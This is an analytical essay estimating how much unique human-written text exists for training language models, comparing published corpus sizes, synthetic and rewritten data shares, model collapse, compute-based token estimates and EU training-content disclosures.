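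Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, obtained 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots after keeping only English text and applying basic filters. They then removed near-copies, documents at least about 75 per cent similar to another. This left 20 trillion tokens when done within each snapshot, but only 4 trillion when done across all of them. They filtered the 20 trillion further and published the remaining 15 trillion. The collection has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

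They preferred the larger version because models trained on the 4 trillion did little better than models trained on text with no copies removed. To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013, from which the stricter procedure had removed about 90 per cent of the text. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on what was left, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages presumably stay online longer, so the procedure had kept their later copies and left mostly poor pages in the old snapshot.

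Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia looked for more unique text in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). After removing near-copies across the whole archive, they obtained 4.4 trillion tokens of original English text from 99 snapshots. They also estimated the amount of unique text in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two popular collections that other teams had filtered much more strictly. The pool behind DCLM covers crawls from 2013 to 2022 (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). The table also includes the web part of an open corpus described in *Dolma* (2024).

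| English dataset | Common Crawl input | Tokens kept (trillions) | Without near-copies across snapshots (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Archive to 2023 | 5 | about 5 |
| Dolma, web part | 25 snapshots | 2.3 | no figure |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | 15 | 4, before the last filters |
| FineWeb-Edu | 96 snapshots | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| DCLM | 2013 to 2022 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, original text only | 99 snapshots | 4.4 | 4.4 |

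The three broadest collections, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC, all indicate that Common Crawl contains about 4 to 5 trillion tokens of unique English text after basic cleaning. Some of that text is still low quality. For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used only the top three of five quality grades of this kind of text. Those grades held 3.1 trillion tokens in the original Nemotron-CC.

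The yield also depends on software. When Su and colleagues changed the program that extracts text from web pages, they got 1,380 billion tokens from 13 snapshots instead of 994 billion. Leaving out the conventional filters raised this to 1,804 billion. Better tools can therefore enlarge the usable stock, although most of the extra tokens in this case were not high quality.

The forecasters estimated that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens. They presumably counted repeat visits to a page only once, since *Dolma* puts the archive at 250 billion pages, which would contain over 400 trillion tokens at the forecasters' average page length. With 45 per cent of pages in English, the 130 trillion tokens would include around 58 trillion of English text. Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion tokens are 7.5 per cent of that, a little below the forecasters' range of 10 to 40 per cent. FineWeb's 15 trillion are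 26 per cent, near the middle of the range.

If the 7.5 per cent yield held across the indexed web, its 510 trillion tokens would include about 38 trillion that are unique and usable. Counting those three times to allow for repeated training gives an effective stock of about 115 trillion. At FineWeb's yield of 26 per cent, the web would provide about 131 trillion tokens, but most would be near-copies. Removing near-copies across snapshots cut FineWeb to a fifth of its size, so training on the full dataset once already repeats much of the text. Multiplying the 131 trillion by three would therefore count the repetition twice.

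Both calculations therefore put the effective stock at roughly 115 to 130 trillion tokens, less than half of the central estimate and near the bottom of its interval. Both are rough because they assume that other languages yield as much as English and that near-copies contain nothing new. If they are about right, text would run out only about a year earlier at the historical growth rate. But the 38 trillion unique tokens would be only slightly more than Alibaba reported using to train Qwen3. In that case, either developers have already collected most of the good text on the open web, or a large part of their corpora consists of other material.

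Open datasets can't show whether the estimate was right, because about 380 of the 510 trillion tokens lie outside Common Crawl. For the central estimate to be right, that text would have to yield about 24 per cent usable text, three times the share that Common Crawl's English pages yield after strict deduplication. This is possible, because Common Crawl respects website owners' requests not to crawl their pages and so may miss a good deal of carefully edited text. Penedo and colleagues also noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. But many pages that Common Crawl has never visited may be obscure or automatically generated, and these would yield less. Neither the web estimate nor these datasets measure books and private documents, which are a further source of text.

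More recent Common Crawl snapshots do not seem to add much new text. For the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia added three crawls from 2025 and reported over 2.5 trillion new tokens from Common Crawl. But 2.1 trillion of these came from a model rephrasing pages, most of which were from older crawls.

### Shortages within the total

Text in a particular language can also be scarce even when the worldwide total is large. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reported warnings from Chinese experts that developers are running out of good Chinese text. Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, compared with 49 per cent for English, according to the web tracker W3Techs. If Chinese has the same share of the web's text, the indexed web contains about 6.6 trillion tokens of it. Filtering would leave between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion, at most 7 per cent of the size of Qwen3's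 corpus. So the large corpora of the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek don't show that Chinese text is plentiful.

Part of the shortage comes from limited access. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers, and according to Stan, publishers are adding bans on AI training. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028. The plan covers fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance, so officials may be at least as worried about a lack of industrial and medical records as about a lack of ordinary prose.

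*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists text in languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medical data as acutely scarce. The shortage is far worse in smaller languages than in Chinese. Muennighoff and colleagues ran experiments with 100 million unique tokens, which they noted is about how much text remains in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering a public web collection. By their formula, no amount of repetition could make 100 million tokens worth more than 1.6 billion fresh ones, the compute-optimal amount for a model of 80 million parameters.

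## How much of the reported token counts is new human text

Alibaba is very unlikely to have collected nearly all the good text on the web, even though its 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 are close to a low estimate of the total. The count is that high in large part because developers include other material besides web pages, some of which is not the public, human-written text that Epoch AI's forecasts were about.

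| What a token count may include | Did people write it? | Is it in Epoch AI's 2024 stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Mostly | Yes |
| Repeated passes over the same text | Yes | Only in the effective stock, which allows for repetition |
| Computer code | Mostly | Partly, where it appears on indexed pages |
| Text recovered from PDFs and scans | Yes | Partly, since many documents are not on the indexed web |
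| Human text that a model has rewritten | People supplied the content, a model the wording | No |
| Text that a model generated from scratch | No | No |
| Images, audio and video | Not text | No |

Even the text in the first row is not all human-written, because the web now contains a lot of machine-written pages. Few developers say how much of each component they used.

### A corpus with published parts

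The Japanese model LLM-jp-4 is an exception, because its developers set out to make the whole training process reproducible. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) lists the size of every source and the sampling weight, between 0 and 8, that determined how heavily the developers drew on it. These figures are enough to estimate how much of the pretraining was repetition.

In the first phase, the source sizes multiplied by their weights add up to about 21.9 trillion tokens, and the model processed 6.3 trillion. The model therefore made $8 \times 6.3 / 21.9 = 2.3$ passes over a source with a weight of 8. With the second phase included, the total is about 3.7 passes for sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The web pages with the highest scores for educational value got 1.8 passes, and the model processed less than half of the pages with middling scores.

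| Part of LLM-jp-4's pretraining | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| All tokens seen | 10.5 |
| Repeats | 3.7 |
| Unique code | 0.7 |
| Unique mathematics that a model had rewritten | 0.07 |
| Other unique text, nearly all human | 6.0 |

The figure of 6.0 trillion is an upper estimate because it assumes that the developers used all of a source before repeating any of it. It is also high because most of the English text comes from FineWeb, which contains many near-copies of the same pages. Little of the text comes from PDFs. The two Japanese PDF collections hold 81 billion unique tokens and, with repetition, made up about 3 per cent of the training tokens.

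The developers repeated text even though they left more than 12 trillion tokens of English web text unused, including 8.9 trillion with the lowest educational scores, to which they gave a weight of 0. They evidently expected a third pass over a good page to help more than a first pass over a poor one. Repetition in a corpus therefore suggests that good text is scarce relative to the training budget, but it doesn't show that a developer has used all the available text.

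### Totals without a breakdown

Qwen3's corpus matters most for the forecasts, because its size fits the projected growth from Llama 3 almost exactly. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's researchers expanded the corpus in three main ways. They used a model that reads images to extract text from many PDF-like documents and a language model to clean it up, which added "trillions" of tokens. They used their general, mathematics and coding models to generate trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code snippets. They also raised the number of languages from 29 to 119.

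Alibaba doesn't give an exact figure for either "trillions." If each means at least 2 trillion, people wrote at most 34 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens, and at most 32 trillion came from human sources other than these PDFs. The true figures could be much lower. Alibaba had used 18 trillion tokens for its previous model, Qwen2.5, so under the same assumption, at least 4 trillion of the 18 trillion it added came from PDFs and synthetic text. New languages supplied some of the rest. The amount of ordinary English web text may therefore have grown much less than the total, which doubled.

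The 36 trillion tokens may also include repeats. The report describes three training stages that add up to roughly that total: one of over 30 trillion tokens, a second of about 5 trillion with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, and a last one of several hundred billion with long documents. The report does not state whether the text in the later stages was new or selected from text used earlier in training.

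*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that DeepSeek trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Among the large corpora, the 15 trillion tokens of that training data are therefore the closest to a count of human text. However, DeepSeek's researchers noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the text is not purely human.

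DeepSeek more than doubled the same corpus for its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger multilingual collection, more long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, and filters that remove mass-produced and templated web pages. DeepSeek also added "agentic data" in a later phase of training. Such data usually records a model doing a task with software tools, so much of it is probably synthetic. The report doesn't give the size of any of these parts, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek names no datasets or licence sources. The corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained the two models on 32 and 33 trillion, so they made about one pass on average, unless DeepSeek's count of the corpus already includes repeats.

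A filter of this kind can remove spam that follows a template. It will have more trouble with well-written chatbot text, so DeepSeek-V4's web text probably still includes some synthetic text that DeepSeek didn't intend to use. The stock also includes such text. If it makes up an increasing share of the stock's growth of up to 10 per cent a year, people are adding less than the growth in pages suggests.

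The two largest published token counts are the least useful for testing a forecast about text, because they include images and video. The counts are 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 48 trillion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Neither company gave a separate count for text, so these figures are only upper limits on the amount of text. A model that accepts images typically divides each one into patches, which take up places in the sequence alongside the text tokens. A photograph can take up hundreds of places while its caption takes up ten.

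Different developers also count the same text. According to *Motif 3*, about 70 per cent of the corpus for the Korean model Motif 3, or nearly 9 trillion tokens, comes from pretraining collections that Nvidia has released publicly. This overlap doesn't affect the exhaustion date, which depends on the largest single run, but it makes a series of new models with corpora of 10 to 15 trillion tokens poor evidence that developers keep finding new text. The text Motif 3's developers took from Nvidia also includes synthetic text as well as web pages.

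### An upper limit for one corpus

A better estimate is possible for Trinity Large, a model that the American company Arcee AI released in 2026. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, assembled the mixture and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code.

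If all 8 trillion went into the mixture of 20 trillion, synthetic text made up 40 per cent of it. The developers sampled the 17 trillion in proportion, so the amount of human text in training was at most about

$$17 \times \left(1 - \frac{8}{20}\right) = 10.2 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

The 10.2 trillion tokens are fewer than the 12 trillion that Databricks used for DBRX two years earlier, and well below the headline figure of 17 trillion. They would include code and any repeated passes, so the amount of unique human prose was probably lower.

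The estimate is weakest in assuming that all the synthetic text went into the large model's mixture. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the 8 trillion synthetic tokens as a key part of preparing the data but don't say how many ended up in that mixture. Some may have gone to the two smaller Trinity models, which used a separate mixture of 10 trillion tokens. If only half the synthetic text went into the large model's mixture, up to 13.6 trillion of its tokens could be human text.

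The synthetic share is firmer for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) reports that 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens, or 30 per cent, are synthetic, which leaves 4.4 trillion tokens of original text. Tramel puts the synthetic share for Microsoft's Phi-4 at about 40 per cent.

The range of 30 to 40 per cent does not hold for every recent corpus. Developers who publish a synthetic share tend to be those who rely on synthetic text and are proud of it. Rewritten mathematics made up only about 1 per cent of the tokens LLM-jp-4 saw in pretraining, and DeepSeek reported deliberately using no synthetic text for V3. But Qwen3 clearly uses a lot of it, since its developers also generated trillions of tokens.

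### Rewriting a page instead of repeating it

Most of the synthetic text in Trinity Large is rewritten text. A developer gives a model a good web page and asks it to rewrite the content, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a textbook. The facts come from the page, and the model supplies only the wording and arrangement. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, tested whether training on rewritten text teaches a model more than training on the original again.

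*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot's researchers prompted a model to rewrite text in varied styles and from varied points of view. They split long documents into pieces, had the model rewrite each piece with the preceding text as context, and joined the results. They checked that each rewrite agreed with its source. To test this method, they continued training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

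| Versions of the text | Passes over each | SimpleQA accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94 |

In each case, the model went through the same content ten times. Ten different versions beat ten passes over the original by about five points, and a single rewritten version repeated ten times gave 3.6 of those points. Most of the gain therefore came from something about the rewriting other than variety, although Tramel cites the result as evidence that variety matters more than volume. The rewritten passages may have stated facts more plainly, or in a form closer to the test questions. The rewriting model may also have added knowledge of its own, though the checks were supposed to limit this.

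This is one small experiment, with one kind of text and one test. Moonshot reported similarly encouraging results with other large collections of factual text, but rewrote each at most twice. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes and translated some from other languages into English. Moonshot did not report how much of the 15.5 trillion tokens was synthetic. It said that problems including factual errors and the difficulty of covering varied subjects still had to be solved before rewriting could support much larger corpora.

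Rewriting may be especially useful for models like Kimi K2 that use only some of their parameters for each token. Tramel says practitioners find that repetition becomes harmful in such models after about two passes, compared with about four in ordinary ones. If so, the forecasters' allowance of three uses per token is slightly too generous for most current large models, and a developer would have good reason to rewrite text before using it a second or third time.

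### How much synthetic text helps

The largest controlled comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which researchers at Meta used the same procedure to train more than 1,000 models on web text, rewritten web text, generated textbooks and various combinations. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. But models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same error with 5 to 10 times less training, at least with the larger amounts of data in the study. The best share of rewritten text varied with model size and the amount of data, but settled at around 30 per cent.

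Models trained only on textbooks written from scratch had notably higher errors in many subject areas, especially when there was little data. This may be because a developer who generates textbooks has to think of every topic a model should know about, whereas one who rewrites web pages starts with the web's range of topics. The study also found that using models with more than about 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting did not necessarily produce better training text.

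If a fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone the exhaustion date by almost two years at the historical rate of growth. But the saving measures how soon a model reaches a given error, not how good the model can eventually become.

*BeyondWeb*, the 2025 study on which DatologyAI based its rewriting for Trinity, gives a similarly large figure. By Tramel's account, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb text was as accurate as one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public collection, which is nearly eight times as much text. In another comparison, a model scored 46.2 per cent when the synthetic text continued existing passages, 46.7 per cent when it summarized them, and 50.4 per cent with BeyondWeb's mixture of rewriting methods. Models trained on text from a single method also stopped improving sooner.

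These results should be discounted somewhat because DatologyAI's business is preparing such data, and because part of the advantage over RedPajama could come from choosing better pages to rewrite. In an earlier study that Tramel describes, 85 billion tokens of rewritten text were worth about 300 billion tokens of ordinary web text, or about 3.5 times as many.

Liu and colleagues, who developed LLM-jp-4, tested five changes to their training corpus. One change added 67 billion tokens of mathematical web pages that a model had selected and rewritten. They continued training eight copies of a model for about 210 billion tokens each, with different combinations of the changes. Adding the mathematical pages was the only change that clearly improved the average score on one set of tests, and none of the changes clearly improved it on the other set. The researchers didn't compare the rewritten pages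 with the originals, so the extra mathematics might have helped just as much without the rewriting.

Synthetic text is most likely to add something that its source didn't contain when it is code or mathematics. A developer can run a generated program, or compare a generated answer with a known one, and throw away the failures. These checks bring in information from outside the model. Tramel reports that rewriting code raised scores on a programming test by 17 percentage points more than filtering it for quality did. A developer can check a model's account of a historical event only against what people have written.

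### Model collapse

Many people first heard of synthetic training text through a 2024 Nature paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which warned of "model collapse". The researchers trained a model, then trained each successive model on the previous one's output. Over the generations, the text lost its variety. A model trained on a limited sample tends to produce rare words and facts too seldom, so the next model's training text contains fewer of them, and eventually they disappear.

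Tramel stresses that each generation's output replaced the earlier data in that experiment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it.

A simple calculation shows why keeping the old data makes so much difference. Suppose the "model" is just an estimate of an average, made from $T$ human observations with variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/T$. The model then generates $T$ new observations around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If each generation learns only from the one before, every generation adds a fresh error of the same size, and after $n$ generations the expected squared error is

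$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{T}.$$

It grows without limit. If each generation instead learns from everything so far, the newest batch is only one part in $n$ of the data, so it shifts the estimate by only $1/n$ of its own error. The expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if new data replaces the old and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, even though human observations make up a shrinking share of the total.

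But ten batches of human observations would have cut the error to a tenth of the original. The synthetic batches did limited harm and no good, because they contained no information that the first batch lacked. A language model is far more complicated than an average, and developers select, check and rewrite what their models produce, which is how the mixtures in Meta's study could help. Still, avoiding collapse is a much lower standard than replacing human text, so the reply does not show that the shortage is over, although some people cite it as if it did.

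The danger also depends on whether the developer controls the mix of human and synthetic text. Developers who generate synthetic text know which tokens are synthetic and can keep the human originals, but nobody can reliably separate the two on the public web. DeepSeek's researchers said they filtered out mass-produced pages because of the risk of collapse, which suggests that they worried more about other people's synthetic text than their own.

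### Whether rewritten text should count

For judging whether developers are running short of human text, a page and its three rewritten versions should count as one page, because rewriting adds nothing to what people have published. The developers of Trinity Large and Kimi K2 chose good pages to rewrite and may well have included the originals in the corpus too.

Yet the forecasters' effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for about three uses of each unique token. Rewriting serves the same purpose as repetition, perhaps better, so it makes sense to compare a total that includes rewritten text with the 300 trillion, and the unique pages behind that total with the figure of about 100 trillion unique tokens. Moonshot rewrites each text at most twice, which makes up to three uses counting the original and happens to match the forecasters' allowance.

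Rewriting adds to the stock of unique text only when it makes usable a page that developers would otherwise have discarded. For instance, a model might clearly restate a useful fact from a badly organized page. Rewriting such pages would leave more of the web usable than filtering alone. Each page would add its original length to the stock, however long the new version is. Text that a model generates without a source page shouldn't count as human text.

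The choice considerably affects how accurate the 2024 forecast looks for Qwen3. The table shows the results for several possible synthetic shares, with all synthetic text left out. These results are based on the assumption that people wrote all 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's corpus.

| Synthetic share of Qwen3's corpus | Human text (trillions) | Growth from Llama 3 in a year | Share of 100 trillion unique tokens |
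|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 2.4 times | 36 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 32 | 2.2 times | 32 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 25 | 1.7 times | 25 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 22 | 1.4 times | 22 per cent |

Alibaba has ruled out the first row by saying that it generated "trillions" of synthetic tokens. If more than about a fifth of the corpus was synthetic, human text grew by less than 1.9 times a year, the bottom of the forecasters' range, and "trillions" could mean a share above or below that. Corpora therefore grew as predicted from 2024 to 2025 in total tokens, but may not have done so in human text. The forecast of the amount of text is better supported. It projected only 24 trillion tokens for 2025, and Qwen3 would have contained that much human text even if 30 per cent of its corpus was synthetic.

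The 2022 forecast failed regardless of this choice. For Qwen3's training data to contain no more than 11 trillion tokens of human text, almost 70 per cent of it would have to be synthetic. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence, because its developers used 15 trillion tokens without deliberately including any synthetic text. Some of that text was Chinese, and the 2022 estimate was for English. But the forecasters had expected a general shortage of good text, and DeepSeek did not run into one at 11 trillion tokens.

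A constant synthetic share would have little effect on the exhaustion date. If 40 per cent of every corpus were synthetic and corpora grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the human part would reach any given size about seven months later than the total. A rising share would matter much more, because the total could keep growing after the human part had stopped. A developer could then announce a corpus of 300 trillion tokens in 2028, the median exhaustion date, having used no more human text than Alibaba did in 2025.

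## What can be inferred about laboratories that do not publish their corpora

Epoch AI's forecasts are about the largest training run of each year, but the companies most likely to carry out that run mostly don't publish token counts. Epoch AI's table of training datasets, which runs to August 2025, has no entries for Anthropic's Claude models or Google's Gemini models. Google's last entry is PaLM 2, from May 2023, and xAI's is Grok-1, from November 2023. OpenAI has no entries between GPT-4 and gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in 2025 for anyone to download.

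Since 2024 the public record has therefore consisted mostly of open models, whose developers tend to have less computing power. The largest run in the table used $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model, as of September 2025, was $5 \times 10^{26}$, almost ten times as many. Models trained with more computation are usually trained on more text, so the record probably understates the size of the largest corpora. This inference could be wrong, because developers of open models have trained small and sparse models on far more text than would be expected from their computing budgets.

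The bias can also distort growth rates. Meta published a token count for each generation of Llama, and Llama 3 held the record for part of 2024. For its newer model Muse Spark, Meta's official training data summary gives only a very broad size range. When a developer with a large corpus stops publishing its size, the record can level off while corpora keep growing. Some of the pause after Qwen3 could be due to a change in who publishes.

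### From computation to tokens

Outsiders can estimate the size of a hidden corpus from the computation used to train the model. Rearranging the usual formula for training computation, $C = 6ND$, gives the number of tokens seen:

$$D = \frac{C}{6N}$$

Here $N$ counts only the active parameters. When $N$ is public, the result can be close to the true number of tokens, as it is for Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training took $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Dividing that by six times 70 billion gives 16 trillion tokens, and the true number was 15 trillion.

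The closed laboratories seldom disclose $N$ either. The newsletter issue *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed. The usual fallback is the compute-optimal formula from the 2024 forecast, which assumes 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares the formula's estimates with the token counts that developers reported. The computation figures come from Epoch AI, except the one for Apertus.

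| Model | Operations | Compute-optimal tokens (trillions) | Reported tokens (trillions) | Reported / compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 11 | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 13 | 30, multimodal | 2.3 |
| Apertus 70B | $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.7 | 15 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.4 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.0 | 36 | 9.0 |

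The formula underestimated every time. It came closest for the two largest runs, as expected if developers overtrain their biggest models least, so it may be more accurate for the closed laboratories' flagship models than for most open models.

The computation is often a guess too. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, several developers had given too little information for a direct estimate, so it had to estimate their computation in another way. It estimated that one OpenAI run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give 86 million chip-hours, and the high ends give 396 million, 4.6 times as many. The compute-optimal formula takes the square root of the computation, so the estimated number of tokens varies by a factor of only 2.1, but if $N$ is known, it varies by the full factor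 of 4.6.

### A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations

For Epoch AI's largest estimate, the compute-optimal formula gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6} \times 5 \times 10^{26}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{13}$$

or 41 trillion tokens, for a model with about 2 trillion parameters. That is a little more than Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Other assumptions change the answer a lot.

| Assumption | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens seen (trillions) |
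|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, half the computation spent on reinforcement learning | 20 | 1,440 | 29 |
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 2,040 | 41 |
| Same ratio as Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 1,460 | 57 |
| Overtraining by a factor of 5 | 100 | 910 | 91 |
| Overtraining by a factor of 100 | 2,000 | 200 | 408 |

There is some reason to expect more overtraining than in the past. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining becomes the best use of computation once a developer also counts the computation the model uses to work out its answers. This is weak evidence about flagship models, because the experiments used models with at most 901 million parameters, and the largest took about 20 million times less computation than the run in the table.

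Sparse models make the calculation harder because the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not hold for them. If the best ratio for a sparse model is 100 tokens per active parameter, a developer would need 91 trillion tokens even without overtraining.

Reinforcement learning lowers the estimate. A model in this stage learns mostly from its own attempts at tasks, so an outsider can't use the computation to estimate how much human text the developer has. Nor can an outsider infer a larger corpus from a newer model or a bigger budget. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could get more out of the later stages of training. Yet by the same analysis, OpenAI's yearly spending on computation for research and development rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025.

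Excluding the extreme case, the estimates range from 29 to 91 trillion tokens. The 2024 forecast projected that the largest corpus would contain 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026, so the closed laboratories could easily be keeping up with it, even though the published corpora appear to have fallen behind. But the estimates count every token seen in training, including repeats, while the forecast counted only unique tokens. If a developer made three passes over its corpus, 91 trillion tokens seen would include only about 30 trillion unique ones.

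The estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations also makes the forecast for computation look more reasonable. Reaching $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations by the end of 2028 would take a hundredfold increase from September 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. Starting from the largest run in the public record, it would take more than sixfold growth a year.

### The 150 trillion tokens of gpt-oss-120b

Epoch AI's table lists the dataset size for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ data points, or 150 trillion. If that were a corpus of text, it would equal half the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and exceed the 100 trillion unique tokens behind that estimate. OpenAI would then have come close to full use in August 2025, three years before the median date.

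OpenAI itself has never given such a figure. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a text-only dataset with "trillions of tokens". It also reports 5.13 billion active parameters and 2.1 million H100 chip-hours of training.

Epoch AI's table doesn't explain where the 150 trillion came from, but it lists $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the model, and dividing that by six times 5.13 billion gives 159 trillion tokens. The same calculation for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gives 25 trillion, close to the 23 trillion in the table. The listed figures are therefore very probably estimates of tokens seen, calculated from the amount of computation.

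They depend on how many operations each chip performed. The $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations come to $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ per chip-hour, about a third of an H100's maximum with 8-bit numbers. The maximum with 16-bit numbers is half as high, and OpenAI doesn't say which it used in pretraining. Apertus's main training run, on chips of the same generation, achieved about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per chip-hour. Its developers thought 90 days on 4,096 chips was a realistic plan with overheads included, which is about $0.8 \times 10^{18}$ per chip-hour.

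| Assumption about gpt-oss-120b | Operations | Tokens seen (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate of computation | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 159 |
| Apertus's rate in its main run | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 77 |
| Apertus's rate with overheads | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 52 |
| Apertus's rate in its main run, half the hours spent on reinforcement learning | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 38 |

The last row is included because the 2.1 million hours may cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. They probably cover pretraining alone, since OpenAI gives them under the heading of pretraining and describes reinforcement learning in a separate section. However, the phrase "training run" could include both, and OpenAI said when it announced the models that their later training included a "high-compute RL stage".

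Even if the model was trained on 150 trillion tokens, some of them were very likely repeats. OpenAI describes one dataset for both models, but by Epoch AI's figures the larger model was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as the smaller one. OpenAI may have trained the smaller model on only part of the dataset, or the larger one on many passes over it. The announcement also describes the dataset as mostly English, which at this size would mean at least 75 trillion tokens of English. About 45 per cent of the web is in English, so only some 45 trillion of the 100 trillion unique tokens of usable text would be in English. To make up the difference, OpenAI would have had to repeat text, generate it, or get a great deal from outside the public web.

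The estimate also implies about 29,000 tokens per active parameter, almost 1,500 times the Chinchilla ratio. That isn't impossible, since training such a small model takes little compute per token. On these assumptions, gpt-oss-120b was probably trained on at least as many tokens as Qwen3, but training a very sparse model can use less of the chips' capacity than training Apertus did, which would lower every estimate. The estimate is weak evidence that anyone has used half the stock.

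### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This could in principle settle the question, but the summary can be too coarse to do so. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the size of the training data after processing and before training, which should be closer to the number of unique tokens than to the number seen during training. For text, developers only have to select one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

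Databricks had passed 10 trillion tokens with DBRX in March 2024, more than a year before the Commission published the template. Developers with 11 trillion and 300 trillion tokens would both tick the box for more than 10 trillion, so the answers can't be used to test the 2024 forecast. The Commission kept the ranges broad to protect trade secrets, and it doesn't ask for the proportions of different sources. The reported size also covers all stages of training, so even an exact figure would include data used after pretraining.

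OpenAI ticked the top box for GPT-5.2, which went on the EU market in December 2025. It ticked the same box in its April 2026 summary for GPT-5.5 and in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September. OpenAI's corpus could have doubled or stayed the same size over those nine months.

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven entries available by July 2026. Six were in the top range for text, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The other five were in the middle range. Maynard notes that the companies report all of this themselves and that nobody audits it.

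The range may appear even when a more precise number is already public. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 33 trillion tokens, but Nvidia's page for the model (2026) gives the size of the training data as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens". DeepSeek's separate technical documentation for V4 (2026) describes the sources in general terms and gives no size.

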